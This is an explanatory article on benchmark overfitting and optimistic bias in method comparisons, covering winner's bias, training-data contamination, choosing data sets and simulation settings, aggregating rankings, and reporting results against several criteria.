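# Defences against benchmark overfitting: robustness checks, diverse benchmarks and independent re-evaluation

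## How a method and its evaluation come to fit each other

Researchers who develop a new method for analysing data usually support it by running it and several existing methods on the same data, scoring the results and reporting which did best. Statistics, bioinformatics and machine learning all rely on such comparisons, because theory alone seldom settles which of two methods will work better in practice. Many of these comparisons use a benchmark, a fixed set of data or tasks with a scoring rule. A "method" here can be a statistical test, a program that sorts tumours into types or a large language model, in each case together with its preprocessing and settings.

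The people who compare a new method with others are often the people who built it. They can adjust both the method and the test until the method scores well. Part of the score then reflects the fit between this method and this test, and that part doesn't carry over to other data. This is called benchmark overfitting. Researchers have proposed several defences, from testing on more data sets to having outsiders run the test. Each intervenes at a different point in the process, and which one helps depends on how the fit arose.

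### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a team has built a new classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. This one uses a patient's blood measurements to predict whether they have a certain disease. The team wants to show that it beats an older classifier that hospitals use.

The team first needs data, such as patient records from five hospitals. It could also generate artificial patients by computer. One way of generating them, with its parameters, is called a simulation setting. The team then needs competing methods, here just the older classifier. Someone has to choose that classifier's settings too, and an afternoon of tuning could raise its score by several points. Finally, the team needs a criterion for measuring quality. The obvious one is accuracy, the share of patients the program classifies correctly, but if 5 patients in 100 are ill, a program that calls everybody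 healthy is 95% accurate. The team could also measure running time or the number of missed cases.

After the runs the team has ten numbers and wants one verdict.

| Accuracy (%) | New classifier | Old classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital 1 | 91 | 90 |
| Hospital 2 | 84 | 83 |
| Hospital 3 | 78 | 77 |
| Hospital 4 | 88 | 87 |
| Hospital 5 | 60 | 70 |
| Mean | 80.2 | 81.4 |

The new classifier wins at four of the five hospitals but loses on average. Counting wins and taking the mean are both ordinary rules of aggregation (turning many scores into one ranking), but here they produce different winners. The result would also depend on how a crash was scored. If the new classifier had failed to run at hospital 5, leaving that hospital out would put it one point ahead on average, while counting the failure as zero would put it 13 points behind.

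*Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) divides a study's design into the data sets, the competing methods and the criteria, and counts aggregation among the criteria. The doctoral thesis *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods* (Sauer, 2025) makes the analysis of the scores a separate fourth part, covering aggregation and the handling of missing results. (Sauer previously published as Nießl.) These four parts make up the evaluation design.

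### Two directions of overfitting

New methods tend to do worse in later studies than in the papers that introduced them. To try to explain this, Nießl and colleagues describe how a method can come to fit an evaluation design and how a design can come to fit a method.

In "overfitting of study design to method", the team leaves the classifier as it is and changes the evaluation. It might add a sixth hospital where it expects to do well, drop the fifth because the records look poor, or count wins instead of taking the mean as planned. Nießl and colleagues accept some of these changes. A favourable design is acceptable to them if it is chosen at the planning stage and the paper states it clearly, and so is a later change of criterion if the first one behaved badly for every method and the paper reports the change. They object to keeping or dropping results according to whether those results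 support the message the researchers want.

In the other direction, "overfitting of method to study design", the five hospitals stay the same and the classifier changes. The team alters a step, reruns the comparison, keeps the change if the score rises and tries another. Boulesteix (2015), in *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research*, gives the example of a new support vector machine (a standard kind of classifier) that its developers score by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of a data set and scoring on the rest. Each score is sound at first, because the program was not trained on the cases it had to classify. But the developers use the scores to decide which changes to keep, so after many rounds the method itself is fitted to those data sets. Cross-validation gives no protection against this, which is different from the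 overfitting that machine-learning courses warn about, where a trained program fits its training data too closely.

This second direction is hard to police because developing a method consists of trial and error. Nießl and colleagues concede that it is difficult to say when improvement turns into overfitting. It can also happen across a whole field rather than within a single team. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, describes how a field that competes on one benchmark ends up with techniques suited to it, much as if everybody had tuned on the same data.

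### Sauer's account of the mechanism

Whether the method is fitted to the evaluation or the evaluation to the method, the result is optimistic bias. Sauer defines this as a systematic shift of a study's conclusions towards what its authors hoped for, relative to what neutral researchers would have concluded on the same question. That comparison is hypothetical, so the bias is hard to prove in any one study. A proper check would need several neutral teams, each as skilled with the methods as the original authors, to repeat the work.

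The bias requires choices in an evaluation that could reasonably have been made differently and that affect the result. Psychologists named these choices researcher degrees of freedom. Evaluations involve many of them because the question behind a study is usually vague. A team that asks whether its classifier "works better" still has to decide which patients to include and what "better" means, and many designs would answer the question equally well. Even the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random draws, is such a choice. These choices can have a large effect. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) compared language models under 26 test configurations that a practitioner could defend, and four different models each ranked first in at least one of them.

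A team that makes its free choices blindly adds only noise, because it will be unlucky about as often as lucky. Bias arises only if the team also knows which choices help. Sauer calls this data leakage, a term from prediction modelling, where it means that information from the test data gets into the building of a model. Here the information is about the study's outcome. The team can get it from preliminary results or have it beforehand. For example, developers can guess which method will win without a trial run if they tune their own carefully and leave the rival at its default settings, or if they generate artificial data according to their own method's assumptions.

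The team can also report selectively, giving the count of wins but not the mean. If it gave both, readers could judge for themselves. Sauer uses "selective reporting" more broadly than most authors do, to include giving a purely practical reason for a choice guided by expectation, or not mentioning the choice at all. A team can even change its research question after seeing the results. If the classifier does well only on older patients, the team can present the paper as a study of older patients.

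This can happen without anyone cheating. Sauer thinks researchers mostly do it without noticing, because people resolve ambiguity in their own favour. Hospital 5's records may really have gaps, which would be a good reason to drop it, but the team looked for gaps because the score was bad and never checked the other four hospitals as closely. Ordinary research involves many choices like this, such as which results to leave out to meet a journal's page limit, or how to change a program's settings when it crashes halfway through.

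Incentives have the same effect. Sauer quotes the preprint of a comment in which the developers of MBCdeg, a method for finding genes whose activity differs between groups, explained why they had claimed high performance for it. They wrote that a new method "needs to have some merits" for a journal to accept it. The published version of the comment does not include that sentence.

Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) reran such models with many plausible instructions and found that most of the scores their developers had reported were above the median. Developers would produce this pattern if they reported results from the prompt that worked best during development, even without intending to game the benchmark. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) list ten forms of cherrypicking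 and mark five as plausibly accidental, including tuning rival methods less than one's own. They class training with many random seeds and keeping the best run as deliberate.

### The best of twenty

Selection can inflate a score even when no variant is better than the others. Suppose the team tests twenty variants of its classifier on the same 1,000 patients, and every variant has a true accuracy of 80%. The measured accuracies will still scatter around 80%, with a standard error (the typical size of the scatter) of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. The team then reports the highest of the twenty.

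The largest of twenty independent, normally distributed errors with equal variances is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) tabulates the expected maximum for twenty candidates as 0.418 times the square root of their total variance, which is 0.418 × √20 standard errors when the variances are equal. With a standard error of 1.26 percentage points, the largest error averages 2.4 points, so the team can expect to publish about 82.4% for a classifier that is right 80% of the time.

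The excess grows more slowly as variants are added, from 0.7 points for the better of two to 1.5 for the best of five, 2.4 for the best of twenty and 2.8 for the best of fifty. A larger test shrinks the excess, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of patients, so halving it would take 4,000.

The real figure would be smaller, because all twenty variants are tested on the same 1,000 patients. If the sample happens to contain many easy cases, every variant scores too high. This shared luck does not change how the variants rank, and it averages to zero over possible samples, so only the luck that differs between variants contributes to the excess.

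Related methods tend to be right and wrong on the same cases. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 programs that classify photographs from the ImageNet benchmark. On average, two programs were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. The invented example allows a rough estimate of how much such agreement reduces the excess. Two classifiers with 80% accuracy and independent errors would differ, one right and the other wrong, on 32% of patients. The excess is proportional to the square root of the share on which they differ, so at 85% agreement it falls from 2.4 points to about 1.6. At 95% agreement, which seems plausible for small variations on one program, it is about 0.9.

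In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar case. Every variant had a true accuracy of 59.6% and was tested on the same 500 items. On average, the best of twenty variants scored 3.7 points too high, compared with about 4.1 if their errors had been independent. The difference was probably small because the simulated variants had little in common beyond the difficulty of the items. They also compared two equally good systems, one that had tried twenty variants and one that had tried three. The system with twenty scored higher in 86.3% of trials, so a comparison of best scores partly measures how many variants were tried. When they selected the best variant on some of the items and scored it on the rest, the excess fell to 0.1 points. This result supports the use of held-out data, which developers set aside during development and use only for the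 final test.

Picking the option with the highest score is still sensible. Viakhirev and colleagues chose among eight configurations of one language model by their scores on 64 shared questions. The winner's score overstated its true performance by 3.1 points, but the winner was only 0.4 points worse than the configuration that was actually best.

The same effect would appear on public leaderboards even if no team tuned anything, because a ranking puts models with lucky scores near the top. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, when it listed 173 models. They estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. By comparison, each new record in 2025 typically beat the previous one by 0.8 points. Across 14 benchmarks, their correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping the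 tasks secret would not remove the excess, because it comes from chance in the sample.

The calculation assumes that the team fixed all twenty variants in advance, but real developers choose each change in light of earlier scores, which could make the excess larger. In the worst case, as Mania and colleagues explain, this feedback makes the excess grow with the square root of the number of attempts, much faster than in the example. The effect seems milder in practice. When other researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (another image benchmark) after the originals had been reused for years, scores generally dropped, but the models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. Mania and colleagues attribute this partly to the similarity between models.

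### Contamination and plain bad design

In the example, no classifier was trained on test patients, and the test influenced development only through scores. In contamination, by contrast, the training data contain the test items themselves, perhaps with their answers, and the program can reproduce them. *Measuring what Matters* points out that this can happen to developers who act in good faith, because language models learn from enormous collections of text.

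*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses current slang to distinguish overfitting to specific tasks ("benchmaxxing") from exposure to the test content ("benchleaking"). In one of its cases, a musical harmony task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro was prompted to list its instructions and produced four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks but that appear nowhere in the task. Tuning by score alone could hardly have produced them. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) similarly distinguishes contamination by single test samples from "biased overtraining" on a type of task. Leech and colleagues, however, also count tuning on the test set as contamination.

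Contamination can inflate a score far more than selection does. In an experiment from *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small language model whose training data included three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.27% on them, against 42.47% for a version trained on clean data. The distinction also affects the choice of defence, because a search of the training data for test items may find contamination but cannot find benchmark overfitting, which leaves no trace in that data.

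Poor design is another, separate problem. The team might test both classifiers on artificial patients far simpler than real ones, or declare a winner on a half-point difference without checking whether chance could explain it. These mistakes could make its conclusion wrong without systematically favouring the new classifier, so Sauer distinguishes them from optimistic bias. Sauer also notes that they make such bias easier, because a team that ignores chance can present a small lead as a real one.

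A method can also do worse when others test it for reasons other than overfitting. Nießl and colleagues note that later users may know the method less well than its developers do, or may apply it to a kind of problem it was not designed for. A worse result in a later study is therefore weak evidence of overfitting on its own.

### Where the defences act

Sauer groups the remedies by what they act on: the researchers' stake in the result, the choices left open to them, their knowledge of which choices help, or their reporting. The same grouping works for the main defences against benchmark overfitting.

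- Testing on many data sets and simulation settings weakens the free choice of data, because one favourable hospital counts for little among fifty. It also makes tuning harder, since a change has to help on most of them.
- Judging by several criteria does the same for the choice of criterion. Boulesteix adds that hardly any method is best on all of them.
- Sensitivity checks repeat an evaluation with a small part of its design changed. They bring the alternatives into view and so work against selective reporting.
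- In a neutral comparison study the authors compare methods for the sake of the comparison and have no stake in any of them. This acts on the hopes that give the bias its direction.
- When developers test a method on a rival's evaluation, they use a design that somebody else chose. They cannot bend it towards their method, and if they come to it only after development has ended, they have not tuned to it either.
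- Re-testing by outside organisations takes the running and the reporting out of the developers' hands. With held-out data it also cuts off the feedback from test to method.
- Preregistration, the publication of a study's plan before its results are known, fixes the choices while nobody has yet seen which ones help. It does not stop a team from planning a favourable design from the start.

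## Testing on many data sets and simulation settings

Even if each of the five hospitals in the example supplied ten thousand patients, the team still wouldn't know which classifier to recommend to a sixth. Testing more patients from hospital 1 only makes the comparison of the two classifiers more precise at hospital 1. The recommendation depends on how much that comparison varies between hospitals, which the team must estimate from only five observations, however many patients it tests.

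### Why the data set is the unit

The new classifier's lead averaged −1.2 points across the five hospitals. The five leads have a standard deviation of 4.9, so the average has a standard error of 4.9/√5, or 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +5, so the data are consistent with a clear advantage for either program.

Two kinds of error contribute to such an average. Let the true lead vary between hospitals with variance τ², and let σ² be the variance that a single patient contributes to the measured lead. With K hospitals and n patients at each, the variance of the average lead is

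τ²/K + σ²/(Kn).

Testing more patients at each hospital shrinks only the second term. Suppose τ is 5 points and exactly one of the two programs is right on 15% of patients. With five hospitals and 1,000 patients at each, the standard error is 2.30 points. Testing ten times as many patients per hospital would reduce it only to 2.24, while adding five more hospitals with 1,000 patients each would reduce it to 1.63.

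For a claim about future patients at hospital 1, the patient is the right unit. But a paper that introduces a classifier usually claims that it will work elsewhere. Sauer describes the target of such a claim as a population of data-generating mechanisms, the processes that produce data. Each real data set is a single draw from one of them. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, compare data sets to the patients in a clinical trial and methods to the treatments. By this analogy, testing a classifier on many patients from one hospital is like testing a drug on many blood samples from one patient, which would not be enough evidence to approve the drug.

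Friedrich and Friede (2022) observe that most papers on statistical methodology rely on simulations and add a single real data set as an example. Studies devoted to comparing methods use more data sets, but sometimes only a few more. Among the comparisons of gene-expression classifiers that Boulesteix and colleagues discuss, one used 65 data sets, another used 22, and the rest used between 2 and 11.

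### Test sets that a whole field reused

For years, image recognition researchers instead concentrated on a few large test sets, which raised the worry that the whole field had overfitted them.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took the images from the original sources and copied the original labelling procedure as closely as they could. They then used both the old and new test sets to evaluate models from about a decade of research. Every model did worse on the new sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

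The pattern across models doesn't fit overfitting, even though a drop of that size suggests it. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the old images, so overfitting should have made their gains smaller on the new images, but the gains were larger. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7, so an improvement from 93% to 98% on the old images would correspond to one from about 84.5% to 92.9% on the new images. For ImageNet, the slope was 1.11.

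Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply a little harder. To test this, they made three versions of the new ImageNet set from one pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying how often crowd workers had picked the images as examples of their class. Compared with their scores on the original test set, the models averaged 2.1 points higher on the version with the images picked most often, and 11.8 points lower on the version that best matched the original in how often images were picked. This gap of about 14 points is as large as the differences among nearly all the neural networks in the study. The experiment could not rule out every form of overfitting, since a loss that was equal for all models would not change their order or their gains.

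Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner test of overfitting. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner. Contestants get no feedback from the private part until the end, so a model that had overfitted to the public part would score higher on it than on the private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

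Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within about two points, and these gaps were scattered evenly around zero. Five competitions had larger gaps. In one of these the organisers had not split the data at random, and three had a public or private part with only 90 to 209 items. The last had a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. In some competitions, the best tenth of submissions, which were the most likely to have adapted to the public part, scored higher on the public part than on the private part, typically by less than one point. They tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against overfitting.

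Later work on language models is less reassuring. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned new problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and several model families dropped at almost every size, though many of the leading models of the time barely dropped. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's own problems word for word tended to lose more, which suggests partial memorisation. This is contamination rather than tuning by score. Kaggle contestants can't pick up the private answers in a comparable way because they never see them.

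The image and Kaggle studies show that developers can reuse a large test set many times without much harm, as long as they learn only their scores from it. But these studies are limited to new items from the same source. A model could score as well on new Flickr photographs as it did on ImageNet and still be poor at reading X-rays.

### How many data sets are enough

Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues (2013), in *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies*, treat the comparison of two methods as a statistical test in which each data set is one observation. This makes it possible to calculate in advance how many data sets a study needs, as trial planners do for patients. If d is the average difference the study should be able to detect and s is the standard deviation of the differences across data sets, the usual approximation for a test at the 5% level with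 80% power is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)².

Power is the probability that the study detects a real difference. To count as significant, the observed difference must be more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall below this threshold half the time, so power would be 50%. Raising power to 80% requires a true difference another 0.84 standard errors larger. The true difference must therefore be 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8s/√N, which gives the formula.

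To detect a mean difference of 2 points when the differences have a standard deviation of 6, a team needs 7.85 × (6/2)², or about 71 data sets. (An exact calculation for the t-test gives 73.) The number rises with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean difference, so detecting a difference of 1 point takes 283 data sets and detecting a difference of 5 points takes 12. Boulesteix and colleagues give an example from gene-expression research, where they describe a standard deviation of 7 points as common. Detecting a difference of 3 points in the error rate then takes 43 data sets, more than all but one of the comparison studies they discuss had used.

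In the 71-data-set case, a study with only five data sets would have a standard error of 2.7 points and would detect the true difference of 2 points only about one time in ten. When it did, it would overstate the difference, because an observed lead has to exceed about 5.3 points to pass the significance threshold, more than twice the true lead. Small studies that report a significant win therefore tend to exaggerate its size, even if the researchers did nothing wrong.

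Testing on more data sets also reduces how much tuning can inflate a result. Suppose a team tries twenty variants of its method that are equally good on average, but each variant suits some data sets better than others, with a standard deviation of 2 points. On a single data set, the best of the twenty will look 3.7 points better than it is, by the same calculation as for the best of twenty classifiers. This excess falls to 1.7 points when results are averaged over five data sets, and to 0.5 over fifty. Larger test sets would not reduce it, because it comes from a real fit between the variant and those particular data sets.

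These calculations assume that the data sets are independent draws from the population of interest, but they seldom are. Boulesteix and colleagues point out that a data set is less well defined than a patient, because researchers split, merge and reprocess data. Ten data sets in a repository may come from one laboratory, or from one large study that somebody split into ten. Observations within a data set may not be independent either, as with the 4,000 Kaggle recordings, which came from seven people.

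A standard formula from survey statistics roughly estimates how much information is lost when data sets are related. If the data sets fall into groups of m, and a method's leads within a group have correlation ρ, then K data sets carry as much information as K/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Seventy data sets in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5, count as only about 23. A team that doesn't know about the groups will treat them as seventy independent data sets and report a confidence interval that is much too narrow.

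Data sets can also be uninformative because they don't distinguish between the methods. In *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking*, Weber, Saelens and colleagues (2019) mention a competition in cell analysis in which several programs scored perfectly on two of the data sets and no program did well on a third.

### Choosing the data sets

Testing a method on many data sets is little use if its developers picked each one because the method does well on it. Boulesteix and colleagues recommend using inclusion criteria, as clinical trials do. Before the study, the researchers write down which data sets qualify, for instance those with a yes-or-no outcome, between 100 and 10,000 cases and few missing values. They then use every data set that meets the criteria, or a random selection if there are too many. This way, they choose a few criteria instead of fifty individual data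 sets, and readers can judge whether the criteria make sense.

There are good reasons to exclude data. Very small data sets give unstable scores, and very large ones may take too long to run. Restricting a study to one kind of measurement makes its results easier to interpret, though the conclusions then hold only for that kind. Like Nießl and colleagues, Boulesteix and colleagues accept a design that favours the new method if researchers disclose this, but they also require researchers to limit their claims accordingly.

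Boulesteix and colleagues are much more critical of exclusions made after the results are known, whether deliberate or, as with hospital 5, in good faith. They suggest that papers include a flowchart showing how many data sets the authors considered, how many they dropped and why, as clinical trial reports do for patients.

Even strict selection criteria can't produce a random sample of data sets, because no register of all data sets exists and every repository, software package or journal that supplies them is selective in its own way. The results therefore hold for the kind of data found in the source used. In *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018), Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues add that whether two data sets belong to the same population is partly a matter of judgment, because it depends on which characteristics the researcher cares about. A researcher might group data sets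 on heart patients and cancer patients together as medical data, and a cardiologist could reasonably object.

TabArena, a benchmark suite for methods that make predictions from tables of data, is an example of systematic selection. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) started from 1,053 data sets from earlier studies and kept 51. If the difference between two methods varies across data sets with a standard deviation of 6 points, 51 independent data sets are enough to detect a lead of about 2.4 points. The suite is "living", meaning that its maintainers add methods and revise the data and procedures over time, so researchers do not have to compete on one fixed list for ten years. Revision is a partial defence at best, because the data sets are public and developers can tune on them between versions.

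### Simulation settings

Some questions can't be answered with real data. To check whether a statistical test can detect if a treatment works, researchers need to know whether it does, and in a real trial nobody knows for certain. In a simulation, researchers decide whether the treatment works. They can also generate as many data sets as they like, which seems to solve the problem of having too few.

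Ten thousand artificial data sets from one simulation setting show very precisely how a method performs in that setting, but not how it performs in others. Each setting therefore counts as one unit, as each data set does in a study of real data, and the researchers invent the settings themselves.

The choice of simulation setting can determine which method looks better, as a comparison of the mean and the median shows. Both can estimate the centre of measurements scattered symmetrically around an unknown value. In large samples, the median's variance is π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the mean if the measurements follow the normal distribution, but only half that of the mean if they follow the double-exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values. Someone who wanted to promote either estimator could choose the matching distribution and run an otherwise flawless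 simulation. The match is harder to spot with newer and more complicated methods. Developers who believe that data have a certain structure will naturally build a method for that structure and then simulate data that have it.

One remedy is to vary the simulation settings widely, including ones that break the new method's assumptions. Another is to estimate settings such as group differences or the amount of noise from a real data set and then simulate data with those values. But researchers must still choose the real data set. Sauer, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data*, cite reviews in which simulation studies of this type almost always used one or two real data sets, usually without giving a reason.

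They propose selecting the real data sets by the same kind of inclusion criteria, from a source that others can access, with a minimum and maximum number set in advance. If too many qualify, they choose among them at random. Each data set then yields one simulation setting. They tried this on two problems.

For their first problem, Sauer and colleagues compared four statistical tests for clinical trials in which doctors grade patients on a seven-step scale. They invented four settings and took others from 15 real trials, which they selected by applying eleven criteria to 270 publications found in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for 2017 to 2022. The invented settings mostly had larger differences between treated and untreated patients than the real trials did, so all four tests looked more powerful in them. The gaps between the tests also changed. In small trials, the chi-square test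 and Fisher's exact test fell further behind the best test in the invented settings. In large trials, the other two tests fell further behind in the settings taken from real data.

Part of the gap between invented and real settings may have an innocent explanation, since some of the 15 treatments may not have worked. Sauer and colleagues deliberately kept trials of ineffective treatments, which a study of how well tests detect real effects might exclude.

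For the second problem, Sauer and colleagues extended an existing simulation study of programs that find genes whose activity differs between tumours and healthy tissue. The original study had taken its settings from one kidney-cancer data set. They searched the same public collection, which covers 33 cancer types, and found 14 data sets with at least ten patients who had given both kinds of tissue. The kidney data were among the least noisy. Their median dispersion, a measure of how much a gene's activity varies beyond random counting error, was 0.174, while the range across data sets was 0.161 to 0.451. All 11 programs did worse as dispersion rose, so the original study probably overstated how well each of them performs.

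The programs' ranking was more consistent across data sets than their scores. Programs near the top on the kidney data mostly stayed near the top on the other 13 data sets, while some lower-ranked programs moved more. In this case, the kidney data alone would have been adequate for choosing a program, but confirming that required testing on the other 13.

Basing simulation settings on real data can bias a comparison. To simulate a realistic amount of variation between studies, for example, researchers must first estimate that variation, and the estimator they use may be one of the methods being compared. The true values in the simulation are then biased towards that method's estimates. Sauer and colleagues suggest running all the competing methods on the real data and combining their estimates.

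Combining values from different data sets can also create unrealistic settings, because a sample size from one trial and an effect from another may never occur together. With 15 data sets and three quantities to set, keeping each data set's values together gives 15 settings, while crossing all values gives up to 3,375. Crossing does make it easier to see what each quantity does on its own. Settings based on published trials may also use exaggerated effects, because journals prefer striking results. Weber and colleagues recommend checking simulated data against real data on the properties that matter for the problem. They also describe a compromise in which researchers add an artificial signal to real measurements from healthy samples, which keeps the natural noise and still provides a known answer.

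### From many scores to one ranking

A study with many data sets produces a table of scores, and most readers want to know which method performed best. Suppose methods A and B have the following accuracies.

| Data set | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 81 | 80 |
| 2 | 82 | 81 |
| 3 | 83 | 82 |
| 4 | 84 | 83 |
| 5 | 60 | 80 |
| Mean | 78.0 | 81.2 |
| Median | 82 | 81 |

As with the two classifiers, the count of wins and the mean give different rankings. A wins on four of the five data sets and has the higher median, but B has the higher mean. The mean is most relevant to someone who will apply the method to hundreds of data sets and cares about the total number of errors. The count of wins is a better guide to which method will probably do better on the next data set. The median describes a typical case but doesn't show how bad the worst one is, so it would be a poor choice if an accuracy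 of 60% could hurt somebody.

Five data sets give little support to either verdict. If the methods were equally likely to win on any data set, there would be a 37.5% chance that one of them would win at least four of the five. B's average lead of 3.2 points has a standard error of 4.2. A's collapse on data set 5 is the most useful fact in the table, but none of the three summaries shows it.

When data sets differ in scale, a single one can also practically decide which method has the best mean, for example if methods differ by 20 points on that data set and by half a point on the others. Researchers often avoid this by ranking the methods on each data set and averaging the ranks. But then how two methods compare can depend on which other methods were included.

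Suppose A beats B on three data sets and B beats A on two. Their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6, so A is ahead. Then a third method, C, is added. It comes last on the three data sets where A wins, and lands between B and A on the other two. A's ranks become 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, averaging 1.8, while B's stay at 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, averaging 1.6. B is now ahead, although neither A's nor B's scores have changed and C isn't the best on any data set. A developer who can choose the competing methods can therefore influence the ranking of the strong ones by adding weak ones.

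Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the tasks are the voters, the models are the candidates, and the aggregation rule is the electoral system. Arrow's impossibility theorem, from voting theory, implies that with three or more models, no rule based only on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that a third model should not affect the order of the other two. The theorem does not apply to rules that average the scores themselves, but their results depend on how each task is scaled.

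They then measured two properties of existing benchmark suites: diversity, or how much model rankings differ between tasks, and sensitivity, or how much the overall ranking shifts under changes that should be irrelevant. Across seven suites that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, more diverse suites were also more sensitive.

If every task ranked the models identically, no reweighting or added model could change the overall order, but one task would have been enough. When tasks disagree, the overall order depends on each task's weight, and small changes can alter it. This complicates the advice of Weber and colleagues, who call diversity of evaluations the key to excellent benchmarking. Diversity protects against favouring a method that fits only one type of data, but it makes the single overall ranking less trustworthy. An unstable ranking also gives developers more to gain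 from choosing tasks that suit their own models.

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed that choosing different tasks could considerably change the relative standing of methods in several common benchmark setups. Their examples cover language, vision, search, recommendation and reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. The same can happen with the table above. A study could pick three of the five data sets in ten ways, and A would have the higher mean in four of these and B in six. If a field settles on one of the ten as its standard benchmark, it will spend years improving whichever type of method that choice favoured.

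Publishing the scores for every data set reduces the effect of the lottery, since readers can compute whatever summary suits them. Strobl and Leisch (2024) argue against the "one method fits all data sets" philosophy and question whether researchers should look for a single best method at all. An average over data sets is meaningful only for a well-defined population of data sets, and they consider it nearly impossible to define one unambiguously. They would rather have researchers study how performance depends on the characteristics of the data. In the table, this would mean asking how data set 5 differs from the others. If it is the only one with many missing values, a user with complete data might choose A and everyone else B.

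This requires more data. With five data sets and twenty recorded characteristics, at least one characteristic will almost certainly distinguish the data set on which A failed, even if it had nothing to do with the failure. The idea that missing values caused the failure would be a guess until someone tested both methods on further data sets with and without missing values, or on simulated data in which only the share of missing values changed. Sauer and colleagues agree with the approach but add that the characteristics must take values that occur in practice. Otherwise, a simulation may show precisely how a method behaves at noise levels that no real data set has.

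## Judging by several criteria

A team that judges its classifier by one metric during development will end up with a classifier suited to that metric. For the disease classifier, the metric was accuracy. Suppose the team now looks at 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill, and counts each type of mistake separately.

| | New classifier | Old classifier | Calls everybody healthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
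| Ill patients found (of 50) | 30 | 45 | 0 |
| False alarms (of 950 healthy) | 10 | 45 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% | 0% |
| Precision | 75% | 50% | none |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that a program finds, and precision is the share of the patients it flags who are actually ill. The new classifier has higher accuracy and precision than the old one, but it misses 20 ill patients while the old one misses 5. Judged by accuracy alone, the old classifier is no better than a program that finds no ill patients.

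When most patients are healthy, tuning a classifier for accuracy tends to increase the evidence required to classify a patient as ill. This prevents many false alarms but misses a few more ill patients. The new classifier misses 15 more ill patients than the old one and raises 35 fewer false alarms, so a team that tracked only accuracy would count the net gain of 20 correct answers as progress.

Luck on one criterion doesn't carry over fully to another either. In the example of twenty equally good variants with independent errors, the one with the highest measured accuracy looked 1.87 standard errors too good on average. If chance errors in accuracy and in a second criterion have a correlation of ρ, that variant will look only about 1.87ρ standard errors too good on the second. This is about 0.9 for a correlation of 0.5, but 1.7 for a correlation of 0.9. Two criteria that count nearly the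 same mistakes are therefore a weak check on each other, and a team gains more from a criterion that measures something different.

Running time is one such criterion. Weber and colleagues found that programs for the same task could differ by several orders of magnitude in how long they took on the same data. Calibration is another. Many programs that search for genes with changed activity let the user set a false discovery rate, the share of reported genes that are wrong. A program may rank the genes well and still report 15% wrong ones when the user set the rate at 5%. A criterion based only on the ranking would not detect this error.

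### How often authors' own methods win

*The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) surveyed 57 papers whose authors had assessed their own methods. Most of the papers that reported the best performance used only one or two criteria. When authors used more than two, most of their methods were not the best on at least one of them. None of the 57 papers presented a method that was good but not the best.

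Norel and colleagues take this as evidence of selective reporting, in which authors show the criterion on which their method happens to be best. They think this is sometimes inadvertent, and they partly blame referees and journals, which make authors "judge, jury and executioner" by requiring them to compare their own method with others.

A team that picks its criterion after the run can often report a win even when its new method is no better than the old one. Suppose the two methods are equally good and the team compares them on five unrelated criteria. The new method has a 97% chance of leading on at least one criterion and a 3% chance of leading on all five.

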